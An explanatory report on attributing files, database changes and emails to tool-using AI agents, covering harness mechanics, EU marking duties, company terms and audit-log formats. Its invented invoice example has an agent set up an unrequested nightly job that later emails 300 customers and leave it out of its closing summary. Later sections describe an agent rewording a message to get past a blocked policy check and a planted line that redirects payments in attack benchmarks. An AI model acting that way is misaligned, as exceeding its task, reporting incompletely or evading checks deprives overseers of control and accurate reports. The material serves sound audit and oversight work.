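# Attributing files, messages and system changes to AI agents that use tools

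## How an agent's text becomes a change in the world

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on other systems as well as write text. Coding agents are the most common kind. A person describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent searches the code, edits files, runs tests and, if it has access, queries databases and sends messages. In 2025, between 15 and 20% of projects on GitHub, the most common code-hosting platform, had adopted coding agents to some extent, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026).

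Attribution means tracing an effect or a piece of content to its source. This is fairly easy with a chatbot, because it only produces text, and that text came from the model. An agent also leaves files, messages, database changes and scheduled jobs, many of them produced by programs that the agent wrote or ran. To decide which of these to attribute to the agent, and in what sense, we have to know what happens between the model's text and the change.

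### The agent loop

A language model executes nothing itself, according to *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. The model generates a structured request, called a tool call. Other software, called the harness, reads the request, runs it and returns the result to the conversation. GitHub calls the harness of its Copilot agent "purely mechanical" because the model's output determines what happens next and when to stop.

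One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, with a list of the available tools and the arguments each one accepts.
2. The model generates a response. If the response contains a tool call, that call is a short piece of structured text: the name of a tool and some arguments.
3. The harness parses the call, checks it against its permission rules and, depending on the settings, asks the user to approve it.
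4. A program runs under the permissions of some account, and a system changes.
5. The harness adds whatever the program returned to the conversation and goes back to step 1.

The loop ends when the model generates a response without a tool call, usually a short message to the user. Everything from the first instruction to that point is one session.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows a real call from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The call specifies a tool (`shell`), a command (`cat README.md`, which displays a file), a folder to run it in, and an identifier. The file's contents come back as a separate item with the same identifier. A single user request can trigger hundreds of such calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a much shorter session, in which a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two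 files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and writes that all three now pass.

In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, every tool takes a name and an input and returns a string of text. The model receives that string, not the change itself. If a script updates a thousand database rows and prints "done", the model receives only that word. If the script also alters a second table but prints nothing about it, the conversation contains no sign of that change, and the agent's closing message to the user will probably omit it too.

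The program in step 4 always runs with the permissions of a user account, and when a coding agent works on a developer's machine, that account is often the developer's. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that a shell command they approve can write anywhere their own account can. The harness's rules are a weaker barrier than they look, because some of them check only the wording of a command. A rule against `curl`, a program that fetches web pages, would not stop a script that fetches them by other means.

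A sandbox, meaning a set of limits that the operating system enforces, is more reliable. Anthropic notes that every program a sandboxed command starts inherits the same limits, so the agent cannot escape them by writing a script to a file and then running it. But a sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin writes that the one in Codex covers only the built-in shell tool and leaves tools from other providers to enforce their own limits. An agent can also act using credentials it cannot access. In Anthropic's hosted service, the agent can push code to a repository without being able to access the token, because the setup step has already added the token to the repository's configuration. A change the agent makes may therefore be recorded under another name.

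### The invoice case

An invented example shows how these pieces fit together. A developer at a company asks a coding agent to correct wrong totals on some of the company's invoices. The company runs the agent for its employees, on a model it rents from an AI lab. In one session of perhaps twenty minutes, the agent does the following.

| Change | What brought it about | When |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to `billing.py`, the program that computes totals | The file-editing tool wrote the text in the model's tool call | During the session |
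| 1,200 corrected rows in the invoice database | A script that the agent wrote and then ran | During the session |
| `report.csv`, a list of the corrections | The same script | During the session |
| New lines in the dependency file, which lists the outside packages the project needs | The package installer, after the agent ran an install command | During the session |
| A message to the finance team | The messaging tool sent the text in the model's tool call | During the session |
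| A nightly job on the billing server | The agent registered a second script with the server's scheduler | During the session |
| Emails to 300 customers | The nightly job | Two weeks later |

The nightly job checks that the totals are still right. It also emails a reminder to the customer for any corrected invoice that remains unpaid after 14 days, using a template that an employee in finance wrote the year before. The job therefore sends nothing for two weeks, then emails 300 customers. The developer had asked for corrected totals but not for reminders. In its closing message, the agent mentioned the fix, the 1,200 rows and the note to finance, but not the job.

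Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's business customers' traffic appeared irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer. A count of tool calls would likely miss the invoice case, because no tool call in that session sends an email to a customer. The relevant call registers a scheduled job, which anyone could have deleted the next morning.

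### Who is involved, and what each can see

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, give names to the parties around an agent. Developers build the system, and they include both those who train the model and those who build the software around it. The deployer operates the system and serves it to users. The user gives it instructions. Tool providers maintain the outside services that the agent calls. In the invoice case the AI lab is the model developer, the company is the deployer, and the firms behind the messaging service and the package registry are tool providers. The user is the employee who asked for the fix. (That employee is a developer in the everyday sense, so "model developer" always means the lab.)

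The deployer can see the most. Chan and colleagues write that it generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, including actions such as tool calls. In principle it also has access to the inputs, though it may choose not to keep them to protect users' privacy. The company in the example could therefore store the whole session, including the text of both scripts. The 300 emails would not be in that record, because the session had ended two weeks earlier. The company can find them only because it also owns the billing server. A deployer that hosted the same agent for outside clients would have only the record of the session.

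The AI lab receives a great deal of text, since the harness resends the conversation with each pass through the loop, but making sense of it is harder. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group separate requests from its business customers into sessions, and that it cannot tell whether the financial trades its models order go through. The exception is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a piece of work from start to finish because the product is its own. Some labs also agree not to keep the text, and Bolin describes OpenAI customers whose data the company does not store at all. In the invoice case, the lab might be unable to tell a script that corrects 1,200 real invoices from one that corrects 1,200 rows of test data.

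How much users see depends on their settings, and experienced users tend to choose settings that show them less. Anthropic found that every action was approved automatically in about 20% of sessions among new Claude Code users, and in over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention. Since that study, Anthropic has made automatic review the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in one popular code editor. In this mode, a second model reviews most actions instead of the user. A developer who works this way might learn of the nightly job from the scrolling list of commands, or only after a customer complains.

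Tool providers see the least, partly by design. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the principle that a tool server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the application that runs the agent. A July 2026 release also removed the protocol's own session identifier, so each request now arrives by itself, with the name and version of the client software attached (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A provider that needs continuity can issue its own identifier for the model to pass back, but this links only requests to that provider.

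So in the invoice case, the messaging service handles one message to the finance team and receives no information about the database. The agent never calls the firm that delivers the company's email. Two weeks after the session, that firm receives 300 reminders from the billing system's usual account, and nothing in them shows that an agent was involved.

### Three questions in one word

Suppose a customer complains about a reminder email, and a manager asks whether it is "attributable to the agent". The manager could be asking what caused the email, who composed it, or who is accountable for it. In the invoice case, these questions have quite different answers.

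The agent is one cause of the reminder email, because the email would not have gone out if the agent had not registered the job. It also went out because the scheduler started the job, the customer had not paid, and the developer's request began the session. Which of these counts as *the* cause depends on what the manager wants to know, but any account of why the email exists should include the agent.

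The answer is different if the question is who composed the email. The employee in finance wrote the sentences a year before the agent ran, and the amount owed comes from the database, where a script calculated it. The model wrote the code that chose the recipients and assembled the email, but it generated neither the wording nor the amount. A detector for machine-written text would label the email "human", which would be correct for the wording but would be no evidence that the agent had nothing to do with the email.

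An agent cannot be the one held responsible, because it cannot pay a refund or make an apology that binds anyone. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, says that humans must remain accountable, but this does not settle which people or organisations. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, calls for the parties around an agent to agree on a baseline set of responsibilities, which suggests that the division is not obvious. In the invoice case, the company is the natural place to start, since it ran the agent, owns the server and sent the email in its own name. It is a separate question whether the company can pass some of the responsibility to the AI lab or to the developer who never looked at the scheduler.

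The agent is a cause, an employee in finance is the author, and the company has to deal with the customer. One of these answers can change while the others stay the same. If the model had written the template during the session, only the answer about composition would change. If the developer had instead noticed the job on the second day and decided to leave it running, the finance employee would still be the author and the agent would still have set up the job, but the developer would have much more to answer for. The model both composed the message to the finance team and sent it through its own tool call, so the first two answers are the same in that case, but responsibility still falls on people.

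## What counts as an agent's output

An agent's direct output is the content that its model generated, including the text of its tool calls. In the invoice case, this includes the new lines in `billing.py`, the message to the finance team and the text of both scripts. The 1,200 corrected rows are indirect output, because a program that the agent wrote and ran produced them. `report.csv`, the new lines in the dependency file and the customer emails are also indirect output.

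These two terms describe how something came about, but they don't determine whether the corrected rows or the emails are the agent's "output" in a contract, a law or an incident report. Researchers, companies and legislators use that word quite differently.

### Definitions in research and in company terms

Chan and colleagues define outputs broadly, as the results or responses that an AI system generates, and they list actions, such as calling a tool, alongside text and images. On this definition, the agent's command to run the correction script is an output, and so is its closing message. It is less clear whether the 1,200 rows are outputs too. Chan and colleagues mention only the call in their definition, but in the next sentence they give "the results of an API call" as an example of outputs that a tool provider can see. (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.)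 If results count, then outputs include material that the model never generated.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) distinguishes "Outputs", the responses that the service generates, from "Actions", the things it does on the user's behalf, "such as software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions". Anthropic assigns the user whatever rights it has in Outputs, in a clause that does not mention Actions. It makes the user responsible for all Actions.

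A file edit seems to be both. The new lines for `billing.py` are text that the model generated, so they are an Output, while writing them into the file is an Action. `report.csv` is harder to place, because no response from the model contains it. It is what an Action left behind, and the terms have no name for that. The gap probably does little harm here, since an AI lab has no plausible claim to a list of another company's invoices. (These terms cover individual users. A company that builds on Anthropic's models, like the one in the invoice case, has a separate commercial agreement.)

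OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) has no separate category for actions. It defines Input and Output, which together make up Content. The user owns the Output, is responsible for the Content, and may not present Output as the work of a human. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated in November, makes users responsible for the actions that agents take and for the content that agents share on their behalf. The same document also uses "Action" with a capital letter for an outside API, website or service that someone has connected to a custom version of ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic's terms use the word for something the agent does.

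A December 2025 version of the terms for Google's *Gemini Enterprise* makes the customer solely responsible for setting up and supervising agents and for all the actions they perform. So all three companies hold the customer responsible for an agent's actions, whether or not they count those actions as output.

### What EU law requires providers to mark

The EU's AI Act uses "output" in a broad sense and a narrow one. Article 3(1), which defines an AI system, gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs, and adds that outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. Article 50(2) covers only synthetic audio, images, video and text, which providers must mark in a form that software can read so that people can find out that the content is artificial. An agent's decision to run a script can therefore be an output under Article 3(1) without needing a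 mark under Article 50(2).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July, discuss how this applies to agents. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. According to the Commission, the duty to mark covers an agent's action if the result is AI-generated or AI-altered content that people can perceive. It does not cover the model's intermediate reasoning or actions that people are not meant to perceive directly, such as web requests.

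Source code is exempt, as are scripts, database queries, configuration files and comments that form an integral part of the code. The European Commission reasons that the duty exists to protect people from deception, so it does not target content that people are not meant to interpret or act on. The exemption holds even though developers do read code and act on it. The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the first draft of the code of practice that accompanies the law, still classed software code as a type of AI-generated text and asked for advice on how to mark it.

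The guidelines have no rule for files made by a script that an agent wrote. The closest passages exempt simple data processing, output that only reproduces or arranges existing content, and internal analysis that extracts and structures data without summarising it. `report.csv` fits that description. The reminder emails probably do too, since an employee wrote their wording and their amounts come from a database.

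But the guidelines leave open whether the emails would need a mark if the model had written the wording of the reminder and placed it inside the second script. As part of a script, the wording would be source code and need no mark, but two weeks later 300 people would read it as an email. Given the purpose of the law, the emails should carry a mark, because their readers could easily be mistaken about who wrote them. However, the duty falls on the provider of the AI system, and that system would have generated only a script.

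The methods of marking AI-generated content also make it harder to decide what counts as an agent's output. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Signed metadata is a label attached to a file, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. If the script put the model's wording into an email, a watermark might survive, but metadata would be missing unless the script had been written to add it.

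The code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed it as adequate, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply. What they must do depends on the format:

- Text in a container, such as a PDF or a Word document, needs both signed metadata and a watermark.
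- Free-form text, such as a chat message, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough.
- Text shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) needs no watermark, because current methods are unreliable at that length.

The agent's message to the finance team is free-form text, probably a few sentences long, so it would carry no mark even though the model wrote every word. The finance team might still learn that an agent sent it, because Article 50(1) separately requires providers to design agents that identify themselves to the people they interact with. The European Commission gives managing correspondence as an example of such interaction.

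Web pages are hard to classify under both documents. Bontcheva and colleagues list text inside HTML files as text in a container, which needs marking. The European Commission lists markup languages, which include HTML, as exempt source code. A sensible reading is that the visible words are text and the tags around them are code. Neither document makes this distinction explicit, and an agent that builds a website writes both into the same file.

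The duty to mark has applied since 2 August 2026 to newly released systems and since 2 December 2026 to systems that were already on the market. But even with a perfect mark, the manager in the invoice case could not tell which agent or employee was responsible for a document. The Commission says the duty concerns how content was created, not who created it, and advises providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose.

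### Four tests

These definitions suggest four different tests for whether something is an agent's output:

- Composition: the model generated the content.
- Tool call: a tool call directly produced the effect. The call spelled out the change, and no other program worked out what the result would contain.
- Dependence: the effect would not exist without the agent.
- Session: the effect arose during the agent's session.

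Composition is close to the idea behind Article 50(2), and the tool-call test is close to Anthropic's "Actions". The tests give these results for the invoice case:

| Effect | Composition | Tool call | Dependence | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to `billing.py` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1,200 corrected rows | No, the script calculated the totals | No | Yes | Yes |
| `report.csv` | Column headings only | No | Yes | Yes |
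| New lines in the dependency file | No, the installer wrote them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Message to the finance team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nightly job | Yes, both the script and the schedule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emails to 300 customers | No | No | Yes | No |

The edit, the message and the nightly job pass every test. The emails pass only one, although they are the effect customers are complaining about.

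The tool-call test can give different results for identical rows, depending on how the agent changed them. If the agent had put its formula for the totals into a single database command instead of a script, the call would have specified the change, and the corrected rows would have passed the test.

Used alone, the session test also counts things the agent had nothing to do with. If a colleague changed a file during the same twenty minutes, the test would count that change too. It is only useful in combination with another test.

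Every effect in the table passes the dependence test, but so would many that are not in it. For example, without the agent, no customer would have complained and no manager would have asked about the complaint. The result also depends on what we assume would have happened without the agent. In the table, we assume that nobody else would have done the work. If the developer would have corrected the totals by hand, the 1,200 corrected rows would fail the test because they would exist anyway. The emails would still pass, since the developer never wanted reminders.

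Other common situations are harder to classify:

| Situation | Composition | Tool call | Dependence | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent compiles source code that it wrote into a program | The source code, not the compiled program | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent runs a formatting tool, which changes the layout of 400 lines that people wrote | No | No | The new layout, not the code | Yes |
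| The agent copies a customer's record into a test database | No | Yes | The copy, not the information in it | Yes |
| The agent drafts a letter, and an employee rewrites half of it the next day | The half that remains | The draft only | Yes | The draft only |
| The agent deletes an old database table | There is no content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent asks a second agent to write some tests | Only the request | Only the request | Yes | Depends on whether the second agent's run counts |

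A strict reading of the composition test oddly excludes the compiled program, because the model generated none of the machine code. But a compiler only translates, and most people would call a programmer the author of the compiled program as well as of its source code. It seems reasonable to treat an agent's compiled code the same way. The formatting tool also transforms text without adding ideas, but people wrote the text it transforms here. A record that credits the agent with all 400 lines because they changed during its session is wrong about who wrote them.

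The edited letter is both human and machine work. Under Article 50(2), partly artificial content can still need a mark, so the employee's changes do not by themselves remove the duty. If a person writes the letter and the agent only corrects the grammar, the European Commission treats the agent's work as standard editing, which needs no mark. A summary or substantial rewrite by the agent does need one. The composition test therefore needs a threshold, which the Commission sets at changes that affect meaning, style or intent.

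Deletion is the hardest case to account for if output means content. Deleting a table may be the most damaging thing an agent does, but this side effect leaves no artifact to label or own. Someone who looks only at the files and rows that exist after a session will miss it.

"The model composed it" becomes ambiguous when one agent passes work to another, because both may run on the same model. In that case the model did compose the tests, but the first agent's session may contain only the request for them. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another agent. Where that is still true, someone reading the first agent's record may not even be able to tell that a second session exists.

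### Is whatever a script produces the agent's output?

Many of these cases involve a program that stands between the model and the result. One way to deal with them all at once is to say that whatever an agent's script produces is the agent's output. The argument goes like this:

1. The model composed the script.
2. The agent ran the script.
3. The script determined what the result contains.
4. Whoever composes and runs a program that determines a result has produced that result.
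5. Therefore the result is the agent's output.

The first two premises are true of the corrected rows, but the second is not quite true of the emails, because the server's scheduler ran the script after the session had ended. A defender of the argument could reply that arranging for a script to run amounts to running it, just as someone who sets an alarm clock is the one who wakes the household. That seems fair for an email sent two weeks later. It is less convincing if the job runs for three years and several employees modify it, because by then it is part of the company's software.

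The third premise, that the script determined the result, is much truer of some scripts than of others. If a script contains a paragraph that the model wrote and only saves it to a file, everything in the file comes from the script. A script that downloads a web page and saves it contributes nothing except perhaps the file's name. The correction script falls between these two, because the formula came from the model but the prices and quantities were already in the database. The reminder emails are closer to the web page, since the script chose the recipients but supplied neither the wording nor the amounts.

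The fourth premise is true if "produced" means "caused", but it is then little help in deciding who composed anything. If "produced" means "composed", the premise is only as well supported as the claim that the script determined the result. A person who builds a spreadsheet has some claim to be the author of its totals, while a person who prints a colleague's report has caused the printed copy to exist but has not written any of it.

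This suggests an objection to the whole argument, that running a tool is not the same as composing its result. The objection is right about the downloaded web page and about the dependency file, where the installer worked out which lines to add. But it cannot be right about every tool. A model can only put text into a file by using a tool, so if the objection always held, the model would not have composed the edit to `billing.py` either.

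It is more useful to ask where the content was before the tool ran. The new lines of `billing.py` were already in the tool call, as a paragraph stored in a script would be, so the model composed them. The corrected totals were not. The script contained only the method for calculating them, so the agent composed the method but not the figures. This matters when the totals are wrong. The model wrote the mistake if it is in the formula, but not if someone entered the wrong price last year, although a more careful agent might have noticed that error.

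*Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format from the code editor company Cursor, records which code came from AI. It advises that code written by a script "should still be attributed to the agent", but leaves the details to whoever implements the format. It suggests saving copies of the files before and after the script runs and comparing them to find what the agent added.

Cursor's rule is a sensible convention for reviewing code, because reviewers want to know which lines no person has written. Without it, the record would omit code that an agent wrote through a script. But the comparison finds everything that changed while the script ran. If the script also started a package installer or a formatting tool, the comparison would attribute those changes to the agent too. The format's categories do not help much, because a contributor can be human, AI, mixed or unknown, but not an ordinary program.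 A comparison of code files would also miss the 1,200 database rows. The rule therefore does not show that an agent composes everything its scripts produce.

### Labelling, ownership and incident investigation

Whether a single boundary could work depends on what people need it for. Three common uses are labelling content as AI-generated, deciding who owns it, and finding out what went wrong.

The right test for labelling is whether the agent composed the content, because readers use labels to learn where content came from. If the company labelled everything that depended on the agent, the reminder emails would carry a notice that AI had generated them. Readers would wrongly think AI wrote the text, and such labels would make people trust the accurate ones less.

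Ownership depends more on whose material is in the result. Anthropic assigns the user only the rights it has in Outputs, "if any", so the assignment does not cover rights that belong to someone else. OpenAI excludes the output of third-party services from its assignment, and its *Service terms* warn that generated code may be subject to other people's licences. The same terms bear on the copied record, because they say that information ChatGPT retrieves from a connected application can become part of the Output without belonging to either the user or OpenAI. Cursor avoids the issue by stating that Agent Trace does not track legal ownership or copyright.

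An investigator needs a much wider boundary. The composition test and the session test both exclude the emails that customers are complaining about. Dependence is the better place to start, because it includes the emails, the corrected rows and anything the agent deleted. It also includes far too many irrelevant effects, but an investigator can avoid them by working backwards from the complaint.

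No single boundary serves all three purposes. A boundary wide enough to include the emails in the investigation would also put false labels on the employee's writing. A company could use the widest boundary to decide what to record, then apply a narrower one for each purpose. This works only if the records include the facts needed to apply the narrower boundaries. For the reminder emails, the company would have to record that the wording came from the finance template, that the amounts came from the database, that the nightly job sent them, and that a particular tool call had registered the job two weeks earlier.

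## What a log of agent actions should record

No single system holds all the facts an investigator needs about the reminder emails. A program can only log events that pass through it, so where a company records events limits what its logs can contain, whichever fields it chooses.

### Four places to make a record

A company can find records of an agent's action with the model provider, in the harness, in the operating system, and in the service that receives the action. The correction script in the invoice case involves all four. Suppose the agent saved the script as `fix_totals.py` and ran it with one shell command, and the script printed only "done".

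| Where | What the record can contain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The script's text, the command that ran it, and the word "done" | Whether any rows changed, and whether they were real invoices |
| Harness | The same text, who approved the command, when it ran, and whether it reported an error | The 1,200 row changes |
| Operating system | The process that the command started, the files it read and wrote, and its connection to the database | The developer's request, and which invoices changed |
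| Database | Each row's old and new total, the time, and the account that made the change | The agent, the session and the developer's request |

The harness is the best place to start, because the request, the tool call and the approval all pass through it. But its record of the script may be a single line with the command, start time and exit code (a number showing whether the program reported an error). That line would be the same whether the script changed 12 rows or 120,000.

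Operating system tracing works at a lower level, recording each time a process starts another process, opens a file or connects to a network address. It would catch the writing of `report.csv` even if the script printed nothing about it. But if the database runs on another machine over an encrypted connection, the 1,200 changes appear in the trace only as traffic to one address. The trace also doesn't include the reason for any of these actions, and it would be nearly identical if the developer had run the same script by hand.

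The database can supply the missing rows. Many databases can log the old and new values for every change, although a company may have to turn this on. But the log would list the changes under the billing system's account or the developer's, so someone who read only that log would conclude that an ordinary program, or the developer personally, had changed 1,200 invoices.

So the company needs more than one of these records, and a way to join them. A shared identifier is more reliable than matching by time, since other programs write to the same table. The harness could pass the session's identifier to every program it starts. A program that connects to PostgreSQL, a widely used database, could then label its connection with that identifier, which can appear in the database's log. A script could overwrite the label, so this helps more with ordinary mistakes than with deliberate concealment.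 A proposal posted with the IETF, which develops internet standards, has systems pass an "audit context" to one another for much the same purpose, so that separate records link intent, delegation, authorization and execution.

The nightly job would break this link because the scheduler starts it without the harness. The job would carry the session's identifier only if someone had put it in the job's definition.

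### What an audit has to establish

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from the verdict an audit should reach and work back to the records needed to reach it. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Each of the five parts depends on a different property of the system, which they call a dimension of auditability.

| Part | Dimension | What the auditor has to establish | In the invoice case |
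|---|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | What happened | A script set new totals on 1,200 invoices |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | The context | The developer's request, and any refusals, retries and approvals before the change |
| ν | Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with a stated rule | It complied if the rule required approval and the developer gave it |
| r | Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | A chain from the script to the agent to the developer |
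| σ | Evidence integrity | Whether the evidence is trustworthy | Anything from a file that anyone can edit to digitally signed records |

"Responsible" has a broad meaning here, because the responsible party in r can be software. This part of the verdict establishes who acted for whom, but not which person or organisation must answer for the result.

For each dimension, Nian and colleagues measure whether evidence exists and whether it is good enough to use. For actions, coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the log retains for each one. A log that records every shell command but gives only the time it ran, as in "shell command, 14:07", has perfect coverage of those commands but almost no fidelity.

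Context is easy to lose even when the log describes each action well. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent emails a customer after a person approves the message. The log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and that the agent had reworded it and tried again. An auditor who has only the final email and its approval cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the check. The auditor also cannot assume that a step missing from the log never happened. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but they treat the general problem as unsolved.

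The paper argues that all five dimensions are necessary because each can fail while the others hold. It acknowledges that it does not prove that five are enough.

### How one missing field makes rules undecidable

An auditor who checks a rule against a log can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log lacks the information to tell. Nian and colleagues write the third result as ⊥. They prove that, for a rule π and a log L, π(L) = ⊥ if some field needed to check π is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the rule. The proof is short because they define a rule as decidable only if the log supplies all of its required fields, and they say that the result is not deep.

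Suppose a company requires a person's approval before any change to more than 100 invoices. To check this, an auditor needs to know how many invoices changed, when they changed, and whether a person had approved the change by then. The company's log records the number and the time but not the approval, so the auditor can't tell from the log alone whether a change to more than 100 invoices followed the rule.

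That log would be the same whether the developer read the script and approved it at 14:07, or the harness was set to approve every command automatically and nobody looked. No analysis of the log can show which happened.

Recording other kinds of detail would not distinguish the two histories, even if the company stored the old and new value of all 1,200 totals, every file the script opened and every word the model generated. The gap also affects every other rule that mentions approval. The auditor could not check whether someone approved the message to the finance team, whether the approver was a different person from the requester, or whether approval came before the nightly job was registered.

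An approval field that contains "none" is much more useful than no field. If the harness always fills in the field, "none" is evidence that the company broke its approval rule, whereas a log without the field doesn't show whether anyone approved the action.

The result depends on what counts as a required field. If the log shows that a script changed only 80 invoices, the company complied with its rule whether or not anyone approved the change. An auditor could decide that case without the approval field, so the field isn't required there. This matters less for the 1,200 corrected invoices, where compliance depends on the approval.

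### Evidence for the gap, and the cost of closing it

Nian and colleagues also try to show that current agents don't meet these conditions and that better records can be kept without excessive overhead. Their evidence for both claims comes from tools that members of their group built.

Agent Audit is a program that scans source code for security weaknesses without running it. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 findings, 269 of them rated critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

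These findings concern security and provide little direct evidence about logs, since a tool that runs unchecked commands can still log them all accurately and a secure tool may keep no log. Nian and colleagues call the count a proxy, reasoning that a system without basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. Some of the 617 findings may also be false alarms, since only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the group scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, with a later version of the scanner, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw is designed to trust its plugins, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects.

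Aegis, another of the group's tools, sits between the model's tool call and the software that would run it. It checks the call against the company's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median delay, Aegis would add about two and a half seconds to a session with 300 tool calls, which is trivial when the model takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

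This shows that a harness can record a call before running it without noticeably slowing the agent. The measurement does not include the time a person takes to approve a call, which could be minutes, or the resources needed to store and read the records. Aegis also records only the call, so for the correction script it would store the command, its output and the decision to allow it, but not the 1,200 row changes.

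### What recorded agent runs leave out

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about missing fields in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They tried to check rules against recorded runs from three public collections for testing agent security (AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge). Without running any agents, they replayed the recordings through MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against rules written in formal logic.

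They wrote five general rules, each of which requires some kind of approval or consent before a risky action. The rule for destructive actions, for example, is:

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

Under one rule, the agent may take a destructive action only if someone has already approved that action. The other rules cover payments, sending data out, switching off protections, and changing devices or settings.

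Kekatos and colleagues' rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in the AgentDojo runs they used, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. This happened because none of AgentDojo's 6,899 runs contained an explicit approval, so a rule against unapproved payments flags every payment. A simple list of risky words would have performed as well. Approvals were also rare in the other two collections, appearing in 6 of 483 runs in STAC and 2 of 571 in R-Judge. All three recorded the order of events but no real timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own examples to test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old".

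Recording the recipient of each payment can reduce false alarms. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule that flagged every payment caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44.0% of harmless runs. A rule that flagged only payments to accounts absent from earlier account data caught 70.0% of attacks and flagged 24.0% of harmless runs. The comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs, but the reduction also held in a pool of 700 runs from many models.

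The source of a value matters too. When a single planted line made the attacker's account look like an entry in the user's records, the check missed 94% of the payments it had been flagging. The researchers fixed this by trusting an account number only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made. A log can support that check only if it links each result to the call that produced it.

Company logs may record more than these test collections, which researchers built to measure whether attacks succeed. AgentDojo gives the agent one message from the user and then lets it work alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where the agent must ask users to confirm changes, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained clear permission before the agent changed anything. That permission was in the users' ordinary messages, and none of τ-bench's tools records an approval, so an auditor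 would have to interpret each conversation to find it.

### Two current formats

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for the data that programs report about how they run. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation and when it started and ended. Linked spans form a trace, which lets a reader follow the steps of a session in order.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span for a call to a model. It always requires the kind of operation, such as `chat`, and the model's provider. It also requires the model's name and a conversation identifier when available, and the type of error if the call fails. The recommended fields include the number of tokens used, the model that actually responded and the reason it stopped.

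Recording the messages to and from the model is opt-in, because they are likely to contain personal or sensitive information. In the invoice case, the script is inside a tool call in one of those messages. With the default settings, a span for that model call would include the model's name and perhaps the number of tokens it generated, but not the script.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI treat running a tool as a separate operation, `execute_tool`. According to Greptime (2026), a database company that tracks the changes, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.41 required the tool's name in the span's name. The *Gen AI* list of fields also includes a name and a unique identifier for the agent. The conventions may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June and had made no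 official release from it by 21 August.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format designed for auditors. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months, and not a standard. The IETF listed the first version, from March, as an individual draft with no stream (the route a document takes towards publication). A second version followed in August.

Every record in that version has twelve required fields:

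- Five place the record in its session: its own identifier, the session's identifier, the time, the identifier of the previous record, and a hash of that record. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and here it makes later edits detectable.
- Three describe the agent: its identifier, its software version, and a trust level from L0 (no verified identity) to L4.
- Four describe the action: its type, its details, its outcome, and whether the record was written before, during or after it.

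An action's type can be a tool call, a tool response, a decision, a delegation to another agent, an escalation to a person or another system, an error, or a lifecycle event such as the start of a session. Its outcome can be success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated. For a denied action, an optional field gives the reason as a code, such as `CAPABILITY_NOT_GRANTED`.

In August, Sharif added the field that shows whether a record was written before, during or after the action, because a log written afterwards cannot prove that anyone checked the action first. The field also affects how to read the outcome, since "success" in a record written before the action means only that the action was permitted. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the format requires a record before every change to an outside system and expects another afterwards.

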